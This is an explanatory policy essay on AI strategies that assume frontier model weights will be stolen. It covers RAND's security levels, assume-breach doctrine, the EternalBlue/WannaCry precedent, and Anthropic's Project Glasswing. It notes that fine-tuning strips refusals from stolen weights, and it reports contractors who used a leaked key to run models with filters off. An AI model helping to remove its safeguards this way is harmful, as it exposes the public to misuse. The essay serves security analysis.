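# AI strategies that assume frontier model weights will be stolen

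## Model weights and the premise that they will be stolen

A large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run and alter the model. Frontier models are those among the most capable at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known companies that build them.

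Many security specialists doubt that AI developers can keep frontier model weights from the best state intelligence services. Some people therefore plan on the assumption that a capable state will obtain a developer's frontier weights (the theft premise), and ask what developers and governments should do about it. Their answers differ widely, partly because they mean different things by the premise.

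### What a copy contains

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, put the weights file at several terabytes for the leading models. A file that size is difficult but possible to smuggle out, since a few terabytes fit on a portable drive. A thief who copies the file has the whole model, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy.

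The American research organisation RAND (2024) explained that a model's weights matter more than the ingredients that went into them, because running a stolen model takes much less than rebuilding one. Rebuilding a frontier model from scratch takes chips, data and know-how, and the estimates RAND cited put the training cost of GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights needs computing power, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from them.

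A developer cannot recall model weights once they have been stolen. By contrast, Anthropic was able to stop unauthorized use of its models in a 2026 incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it because the model was running on systems that Anthropic controlled. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model by cancelling a key.

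Stealing the weights also bypasses most of a developer's safeguards. Request filters, account bans and usage monitoring run on the company's systems and aren't part of the stolen file. The model's trained refusals are part of the file, but they take little training to remove. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in the process, through fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. A thief can fine-tune the model too, on examples in which it complies, without repeating the long and expensive training that gave the model its dangerous knowledge. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, judged this loss of safety training much more damaging than the loss of the intellectual property.

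### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of how well a developer protects its weights uses a scale from the same RAND study. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Security level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers |
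|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | OC2: opportunistic professional efforts | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
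| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the strongest states put first |

The classes describe operations rather than actors. According to RAND, the top cyber nations can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The same intelligence service may therefore use either class against a developer, depending on how badly it wants the weights.

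RAND's wording is also weaker at the top of the scale. It says systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" the matching attacks, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the attacks matched to that level. Even a developer that reached SL5 would have a good argument that its weights were safe but could not guarantee it.

To reach SL5, an AI company would have to keep its weights on an isolated network except in production use, supervise everyone who came near them, and get its hardware and software from in-house teams or extremely reliable suppliers. Protection would match what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets, with eight independent layers of defence where SL3 has two. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Serving customers from such a system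 needed further research. A year later, Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group trying to make SL5 available to American developers, still listed as an open question whether a company could serve a model at all under SL5.

RAND's experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

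### Where developers stand

Developers do not publish a rating on this scale, so the estimates come from people with incomplete information. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind.

The latest estimate is from 4 December 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither is fully at SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026)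 reports that, according to Rosen, better security would include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can access, which could slow the development of new models.

Anthropic disputes the rating because RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise number, but it matters less for the premise that weights will be stolen. Faisal quotes Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 as placing two groups "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together novel zero-day attacks (attacks through flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about). Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that bar. So whether the right figure is 2.8 or 3.2, nobody claims to have reached the security level designed for a determined state.

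### The public record of theft

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. RAND did, however, count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved an intelligence service.

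The known thefts have been of material other than model weights. Toner's testimony describes the main cases. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American developers. These losses are serious, but an engineer who has read OpenAI's internal messages, for example, would still have to train a model.

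Distillation is also separate from weight theft. It trains one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the capability without access to the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a September warning from three US agencies that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. News coverage often calls this stealing a model, but as Toner told the senators, distillation cannot steal a model.

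There is plenty of evidence that people are trying to break into AI companies, and that some succeed. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). Two months later, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. If three people at a small firm can get in, an intelligence service can presumably get at least as far, though stealing several terabytes of a company's best-guarded data is harder than breaking in.

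The absence of a confirmed theft offers little reassurance, because the public record would look about the same if a state had already stolen a set of frontier weights. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and intrusions by such groups mostly last for years before anyone finds them.

### Certain, likely, or merely possible

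People who invoke the theft premise may mean that theft is certain, that it is likely enough to plan for, or only that nobody can rule it out. The difference matters when deciding which measures are worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that a capable state gets the weights, *H* the harm if it does, and *d* the amount by which an extra security measure would lower *p*. The measure is worthwhile if *d* × *H* exceeds its cost. Preparing for theft is a separate decision. Preparation that would remove a fraction *r* of the harm is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *H* exceeds its cost.

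If theft is certain, then *p* is 1 however much the developer spends, *d* is zero, and money spent on security against states is wasted. A developer that trains a model is also training it for the rival, and the only sensible comparison is between a world in which both have the model and one in which neither does. This is the version of the premise that supports drastic conclusions, such as not building the model or giving up on secrecy altogether.

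Suppose instead that theft is likely, with *p* at 0.7. Preparation is worth nearly as much as before, but security may also be worth a lot, since a programme that lowered *p* to 0.5 would avert a fifth of *H* in expectation. A developer in this position should do both, because a high likelihood of theft does not by itself justify ending spending on security.

The weakest version of the premise, that nobody can rule theft out, supports less. It implies that a safety plan should not rest on secrecy alone, and it justifies modest precautions. It is not a reason to give up a lead (the time by which a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival) that will probably survive, unless the model's misuse could be catastrophic. In that case, *H* may be large enough that the expected harm outweighs the benefits of training the model, even if *p* is small.

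People most often fail to justify the step from a high *p* (the chance of theft) to a *d* of zero (no reduction in that chance from better security). Cutting the chance of theft from 90% to 70% averts as much expected harm as cutting it from 20% to zero. Security fatalism is the belief that theft is unpreventable and protection is therefore not worth its cost. It requires *d* to be close to zero, and the fact that spies are very good does not establish that.

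RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, but *p* also depends on the number of attempts, and RAND warned that many attempts raise the odds that one succeeds. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed is about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender learns from the ones it catches, and even the strongest states mount only a few top-priority operations. Still, a thief who wants frontier capability can choose among several developers and needs to steal from only one.

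The evidence best fits the middle version of the premise. Developers are at around SL3, states can mount OC4 and OC5 operations, and the weights are becoming more valuable. This evidence is strong enough to plan on but not conclusive, because RAND's own experts disagreed widely about the top of the scale.

### When the theft happens

The premise that model weights will be stolen usually doesn't specify when, and the timing matters a good deal. If a state copies a model on the day its developer finishes it, the developer loses its lead in usable models, and nobody has had time to prepare for what the model can do. If the state copies it a year later, the developer has probably moved on to something stronger, and defenders have had a year to use the model themselves, for instance to find and fix software flaws before an attacker exploits them. The time between a capability's first appearance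 and its wide availability is called the adaptation buffer. Early theft shortens it, at least with respect to the thief.

Delaying theft does more to protect a developer's lead than to prevent misuse. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as useful for that purpose a year later, however far its developer has advanced, unless someone has used that year to build defences.

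Even someone who is sure that the weights will eventually be stolen can have good reason to pay for security, because some measures are worth having for the delay alone. One example, which RAND lists at SL4, is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. A four-terabyte file takes about nine hours to send at one gigabit per second, and about a year at one megabit per second. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work and whether legitimate use could continue under them, and a network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

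Repeated theft is worse than either. An intruder who stays inside undetected can take each new model as the developer finishes it, so the rival is never more than days behind. The developer, unaware of the theft, will keep planning around a lead it does not have.

### The conclusions people have drawn

Two disagreements explain much of the spread among the strategies: how much a thief actually gains from the weights, and whether expecting theft makes a developer or a country more inclined to race or less. The main proposals are these:

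- Design systems as if an intruder were already inside.
- Assume that rivals already have every capability a developer has internally, and prepare society for its spread.
- Build safeguards that still limit harm after the weights are in someone else's hands.
- Do not train models that nobody can secure.
- Seek international agreement or deterrence in place of a guarded lead, as some of the atomic scientists urged in the 1940s.
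- Hand frontier development to government.
- Rely on speed, or on open release, in place of secrecy.
- Reject the premise, on the ground that theft is preventable and that fatalism invites it.

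## The "assume breach" doctrine and how far it fits model weights

Computer security specialists have for years followed a doctrine called "assume breach", which means designing a system as if an intruder were already inside it, so that one break-in does limited damage. It is the obvious approach for an AI developer that doubts it can keep spies out, and most of it works for model weights. The exception is recovery, because a company can't disable a stolen copy of a model the way it can disable a stolen password by changing it.

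### From perimeter defence to zero trust

For a long time, organisations defended their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall stopped outsiders, but an attacker who got past it could reach much of the network by moving from one machine to the next, which specialists call lateral movement. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, compared this to an airport where passengers pass one security checkpoint and are then trusted throughout the boarding area. The edge also became hard to find once staff were working remotely on their own laptops and companies were keeping data in rented cloud services.

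In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the case against relying on defences at the network's edge. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust" for the alternative, in which a user or machine isn't trusted just for being on the company's own network. In the reference document for the US standards agency NIST, Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions on a network that the defender views as compromised. They write that machines on the network should "always act as if an attacker is present".

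Microsoft dates its Assume Breach strategy to 2009 and described it publicly in a white paper that it announced in *Red Teaming* (2014). In a fuller statement of the doctrine, Microsoft calls major security events a matter of when rather than if. The company says it made the change because it had watched many other organisations suffer breaches despite all their efforts to prevent them, and not because of a breach of its own cloud services. Microsoft's John Walton recalled in iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure* that his team had been spending most of its money on prevention, and that he realised he needed to think about how to respond.

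The US government made the approach compulsory for its own agencies in January 2022. Young (2022), then acting head of the White House budget office, told agencies in *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* that they could no longer depend on perimeter defences, and gave them until the end of the 2024 fiscal year to meet a set of zero-trust goals. They were to treat every application as if it were connected to the internet, break their networks into isolated parts, and assume that an attacker could compromise any component, including the tools used to detect attacks.

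Microsoft lists "assume breach" as one of three principles of zero trust, alongside verifying every request and granting the least access a job requires. Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* also recommends that customers keep up the measures that make break-ins harder, so the doctrine is not a reason to give up on prevention.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), published by American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, applies the same doctrine to AI. It advises organisations to assume that a breach is inevitable or has already happened. The guidance is for organisations that run AI systems built elsewhere, not for frontier developers, but it singles out model weights as particularly important to protect.

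### Applying the steps to weights

In the design Rose and colleagues describe, a program called the policy engine decides on each request for access based on who is asking, what device they are using, whether that device is up to date and whether the behaviour looks normal. It can grant access, refuse it or revoke it later, and permission to use one resource does not carry over to another. A developer can protect its weights this way, since few people or programs have a reason to read the file. But an insider with a genuine reason to open it may pass every check, and an attacker who takes over the policy engine can approve their own requests. NIST acknowledges this second danger, as SecurityWeek reported.

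Least privilege suits model weights unusually well because almost everyone who uses a model needs only its answers. A customer sends a question to a server that holds the weights and gets text back, without access to the weights themselves. Many employees can work the same way. For the few who must handle the weights, guidance co-signed by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) recommends two-person control, so that nobody can do it alone. Thiergart noted in 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers would probably confine them to data centres in time.

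Segmentation means dividing a system so that an intruder who takes over one part cannot reach the rest. Young's memorandum warned agencies against long-lived keys that can decrypt traffic across the whole organisation, because an attacker who held such a key even briefly would defeat the encryption everywhere. A developer can likewise keep its weights on systems separate from email, office software and the public website. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND study from a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, puts the number of distinct ways to attack weights at 38. With so many, a developer should expect some of its defences to fail, and segmentation limits what an attacker can reach when they do.

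Model weights are easier to isolate than the methods behind them. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), those methods sit in source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a brief conversation can reveal some of them. A developer can lock a weights file in one place, but a thief who reaches a complete copy has the whole model. A hospital group can separate its patient records so that someone who breaks into one clinic's system gets only that clinic's records. Segmentation can't limit the loss of a model in this way, and mostly just reduces the number of routes to the file.

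Microsoft practises detection with two teams. The red team attacks the company's live systems using real attackers' methods, without warning the engineers who run them. The blue team, which does not know when or how the attack will come, has to detect the attack, work out how far it has spread and remove the intruder. Afterwards the teams share everything they did. An AI developer could run the same exercise with a decoy file the size of its weights.

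Defenders have less time to catch an intruder stealing model weights than one attacking many other targets. An intruder who reads a company's email does more damage every month, so catching them in the sixth month still prevents later losses. For a given model, nearly all the damage comes when the last piece of the weight file leaves. Defenders therefore need to catch the intruder before they reach the file or during the transfer, which may take only hours, because later detection protects only future models.

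If the alarm comes in time, the response is much the same as in any other network. The 2024 guidance recommends having a way to block suspicious users immediately and to disconnect all inbound connections to the AI system in a major incident. For a developer with many millions of users, that could mean shutting down its main product because of an alarm that may be false. Someone needs to have the authority to do this before an incident occurs.

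The doctrine stops fitting model weights at the recovery stage. After an ordinary breach, a company resets passwords, cancels keys, rebuilds infected machines and restores damaged files from backups. A stolen password becomes useless once it is reset because the company controls the system it opened. None of these steps affects weights on a thief's own computers. Even if the developer trains a replacement model, the thief still has the old one.

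Some ordinary data has the same problem. Nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again, and when Walton spoke of the need to "recover from data leakage", he can only have meant restoring normal business operations. Weights differ from most leaked data because they are a working tool that the thief can put to new uses for years. Some researchers are looking for ways to make a stolen copy less useful, but developers would have to build that protection into the model before the theft.

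### An intruder inside is not yet a theft

Assume breach supposes that an intruder is already inside the developer's systems but that the developer still has something to defend. The theft premise goes further and supposes that a copy of the weights has already left. The two sound alike, and people easily move from expecting spies to get in to concluding that the weights are gone.

Two probabilities show the difference. Let *b* be the probability that a capable state gets inside the developer's systems, by hacking or through an insider, and *t* the probability that, once inside, it gets a full copy of the weights out. The chance of theft, *p*, is *b* × *t*. A security team that assumes breach sets *b* to 1 and works on lowering *t*. If segmentation and detection lower *t* from 0.6 to 0.3, they halve the chance of theft even if they keep no intruders out. Theft is certain only if *t* is also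 1, and a developer that has followed the doctrine has spent its money on keeping *t* below 1.

A developer's engineers should therefore design for an intruder who has not yet reached the weights, and its leadership should plan for what to do if one steals them. Standard security practice is much less help with leadership's plan, because its usual final steps are to evict the intruder and restore the service, which don't recover stolen weights. However, in one well-documented case, an organisation lost dangerous software, could not get it back, and acted before the thieves published it.

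### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was attack code that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2017), the US government, most likely the National Security Agency (NSA), discovered the flaw before 2014. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years, and a former employee described the intelligence it could gather as "unreal". During that time, Windows computers everywhere remained vulnerable, including those in American critical infrastructure.

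Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which has links to Russia, stole the tool. Goodin, citing The Washington Post, reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that NSA officials learned of the theft and privately warned Microsoft. The company released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. Fortune (2017) reported that experts called the leak an emergency for Microsoft until the company announced late that night that it had already patched the flaws.

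On 12 May attackers launched WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to release them. Microsoft's *WannaCry ransomware attack* (2017) reported that it affected over 300,000 computers in more than 150 countries.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) contains some of the most careful measurements of WannaCry's damage, covering England's National Health Service (NHS). The attack affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 trusts out of devices, and the other 46 reported disruption, some because they had shut down their own email as a precaution. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the full number was above 19,000. Five hospitals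 had to divert emergency patients elsewhere. The health department found no NHS organisation that had paid the ransom, and it did not know how much the disruption cost. The attack would probably have done more harm if a security researcher had not found and activated a kill switch the same evening.

The NSA's warning gave users 31 days to install the patch before the code became public and 59 days before WannaCry. Schneier, a security technologist and critic of the agency, credits the patch with preventing "a true disaster", since without it even up-to-date Windows machines would have been open to attack on the day of the leak. The NSA could not take the tool back from the thieves, but its warning led to a patch that blocked that particular attack on every computer where it was installed.

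The warning did not help people who never installed the patch. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, and most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April, but it could not order hospitals to act on them, and the health department had no formal way to check which ones had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

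The NSA also bears some of the blame. Goodin reports that the officials who warned Microsoft failed to tell the public how severe the flaw was. A hospital's IT staff could not have known that the update fixed a flaw the NSA had valued for years and then lost control of. The agency could arguably also have acted sooner. The Shadow Brokers had leaked attacks on Cisco equipment in August 2016, seven months before the patch, which was reason enough to suspect that they had more.

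An AI developer that suspects a theft could copy the early warning and improve on the public explanation, but it could not count on a patch. EternalBlue exploited one flaw in one company's product, so one update blocked it. A frontier model can be used to look for new flaws in any software, and some of the harm it might help cause does not involve software, so defenders would have to prepare for its capabilities in general.

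### Whether to keep a tool that may be stolen

WannaCry revived an argument about whether the NSA should have kept EternalBlue secret. Since 2010 the US government has had a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency discovers a software flaw, officials decide whether to keep it secret for intelligence work or tell the software's maker, who can then fix it. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, published some of the criteria in 2014. Officials ask how much important systems depend on the software, how dangerous the flaw is if left unfixed, how badly the government needs the intelligence, and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. The NSA's director said the government disclosed 91% of flaws.

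Critics wanted all or nearly all of the rest disclosed too. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted an international rule requiring governments to report flaws to software makers and not stockpile, sell or exploit them. The American Civil Liberties Union, in a statement carried by Snopes (2017), called on Congress to require timely disclosure.

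In a blog post published with the process's charter in November 2017, Rob Joyce defended keeping some flaws secret. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's (2017) summary, he saw a tension between disclosing flaws and using some of them against "extremely capable actors" whom the government might not otherwise detect. He thought the federal government had a vital responsibility to weigh the two case by case.

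Part of the disagreement is about how long a secret flaw stays secret. Schneier and two Harvard colleagues estimated from more than 4,300 disclosed flaws that other people rediscover 15 to 20% of them within a year. RAND researchers, using a smaller, different dataset, put the figure below 6%. The two studies asked slightly different questions, and people inside the NSA say that neither reflects the kinds of flaw the agency uses. The gap matters over a period as long as EternalBlue's. A constant rate of 6% a year would give someone else about a 27% chance of finding a given flaw within five years, while a rate of 15% would give them about a 56% chance.

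Neither figure includes theft, which is how EternalBlue got out. Daniel's criterion was whether someone else would discover the flaw, but an agency could judge that correctly and still have the tool stolen. Schneier's proposal deals with this better than the case-by-case weighing that Joyce defended. He would let agencies keep a flaw for six months, or up to a year in exceptional circumstances, and then make them disclose it. They would keep gathering intelligence with a steady supply of new flaws, and a thief would find fewer old ones to take. It is hard for an outsider to judge how much intelligence the agencies would lose, because the evidence is secret.

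A time limit works for software flaws because disclosing a flaw destroys most of the value of any tool that exploits it, whoever holds the tool. A model developer has no equivalent step. Deleting its own copy after six months would not affect a copy stolen in the second month, so the developer has to weigh the risk of theft before the model exists.

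## Acting as if rivals already have every internal capability

A developer that expects theft can plan from the day training ends as if a hostile state also had the model. This applies even if the company never releases the model, because a spy can copy the weights from its servers. The developer doesn't have to believe a theft has happened, because preparing for one that never comes wastes some money and effort, while failing to prepare for a real one could leave hospitals or power grids exposed to a tool their operators have never heard of.

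AI companies use some of their strongest models internally before releasing them, and never release others. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, call the theft of these internal models the real risk to American interests. Writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, they worry that Chinese hackers could know more about the best American models than American officials do. Officials might then learn what a model could do only after someone had used it against them. Most of Covino and Delaney's proposals are about protecting the weights, and they do not treat theft as inevitable. But an official who took their warning seriously would want to know about every internal model as soon as it could be stolen.

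A rival may also catch up without theft by training its own model with the same abilities a few months later, so preparation for a theft is rarely wasted entirely.

### What the assumption changes in practice

Many proposed safety rules take effect at release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes mandatory outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block the deployment of dangerous ones. He also asks for strong protection of weights, which is necessary because a ban on deployment doesn't stop a thief from using a copy stolen earlier. If a company finishes a model in January and tests it for a July launch, a spy may have been using it for six months before anyone at the company knows how dangerous it is. So the company has to assess the danger when training ends, or earlier, since a spy can steal a half-trained model too.

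Some company policies partly adopt this approach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American evaluation group METR, lists testing during training as well as before and after deployment. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set conditions for storing a model as well as for deploying it. The company has since replaced that version with one organised around risk reports and external review.

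Tests of the version customers use reveal little about what a thief could do with the model, because its refusals and filters wouldn't hold back a thief for long. A better test uses a version that complies with every request, gives it good tools and plenty of computing power, and fine-tunes it on the dangerous subject if that helps. Even this test gives only a lower bound on what the thief could eventually do. Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that someone may later find techniques that make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

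The assessment can simply assume that the weights are public. This is stricter than assuming that one state has them, and it changes which results matter. If anyone can download the model, testers need to know how much it helps a beginner, for instance whether someone with a science degree could use it to make a weapon. A state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from that kind of help. For such a state, testers need to know whether the model outperforms its best specialists or does their work on a much larger scale. A developer worried about spies should test for both kinds of help, because a state that steals a model may lose it in turn, as the NSA lost its EternalBlue exploit.

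The developer should then brief its government before launch. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if AI progress speeds up inside companies, governments may miss an emerging weapons or hacking threat and lose the chance to prepare for it. Briefings carry some risk, since each person who learns what a model can do is another target for spies.

Defenders should also get early access to the model. If a rival may already be using it to search hospital software for flaws, the people who write that software are worse off without it. They can use the model through the developer's servers, so the developer can add users without creating more copies of the weights to guard.

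### The adaptation buffer

Toner begins the case for preparing early by noting that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching a given level of ability falls fast once someone has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Anyone trying to keep a fixed capability, such as help with hacking a power grid, away from terrorists indefinitely would therefore have to monitor more and more people and would succeed less and less often.

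Toner suggests using the delay instead as an adaptation buffer, a period when defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. In cybersecurity, that might mean helping infrastructure operators rework their defences, building the newest models into widely used security products, and planning how to recover from a major attack. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues describe the general aim as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling who builds and gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

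The buffer is the time between when defenders learn that a capability is coming and when attackers get it. Toner describes two ways to lengthen it. Companies can delay attackers' access by keeping new models private for a while, which already happens, since openly available equivalents follow months or years later. Researchers can warn defenders earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities better.

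Theft brings *S* forward. Suppose that testers realise in March that a model due in June can carry out a new kind of attack, and that open-weight models will match it the following March. Defenders then have twelve months to prepare. If a state copies the model in June, they have only three months to prepare for that state's attacks, though still twelve for everyone else's unless the state passes the model on. If nobody tests the model until it launches in September, the state has a three-month head start on the defenders. The strongest reason for testing early is that a developer that expects theft has little control over *S*, at least for the thief, so it has to bring *K* forward.

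Toner writes about misuse by criminals and terrorists rather than spies, and supports temporarily slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Toner also concedes that the buffer may be too short, and thinks our chances are poor if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

Developers now describe their situation in similar terms. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others told organisations in an August letter that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The signatories called this period "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

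### Project Glasswing

By then Anthropic had spent several months trying to use such a window. In April 2026 it announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The company expected others to have similar abilities soon, including some with no commitment to safety. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to give defenders a head start. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners got access to the model, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials.

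The early finds included some very old flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all of these flaws before the announcement.

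On 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla had fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. In June, Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Outsiders cannot see how many flaws the partners have fixed in their own software. But they can follow Anthropic's separate search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the counts of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures as of 2 November.

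| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without one tripled. Maintainers released about 530 fixes in a little over five months. At that pace, they would need more than three and a half years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports came in. Most candidate flaws have not yet been reported to maintainers. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic says this human review limits the rate of disclosure.

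VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher and counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every patch maintainers are known to have released, whether or not they answered the report. The larger figure measures repairs better, but it is still small.

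VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also doubts that the flaws are very dangerous. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the project. However, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while reports wait. If so, the case for urgency is stronger, because defenders cannot count on a flaw staying secret even if the model that found it is locked away.

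The backlog of undisclosed findings is also worth stealing. Anthropic publishes only coded fingerprints of most findings until the disclosure period ends, but it must keep the details somewhere. A spy who stole them would have thousands of leads without needing the model.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

Glasswing's flaws were mostly mistakes in particular programs, which a maintainer can correct. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of the cryptography used on the internet is mathematically weaker than people had thought. Researchers at each company had discovered this independently while testing unreleased models. No single maintainer can fix the problem by rewriting a program, so users have to move to different algorithms. NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers, already provide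 replacements based on mathematics without these weaknesses.

The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to make public and when. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that the agency cited disclosures by AI companies, while a separate joint statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish sooner.

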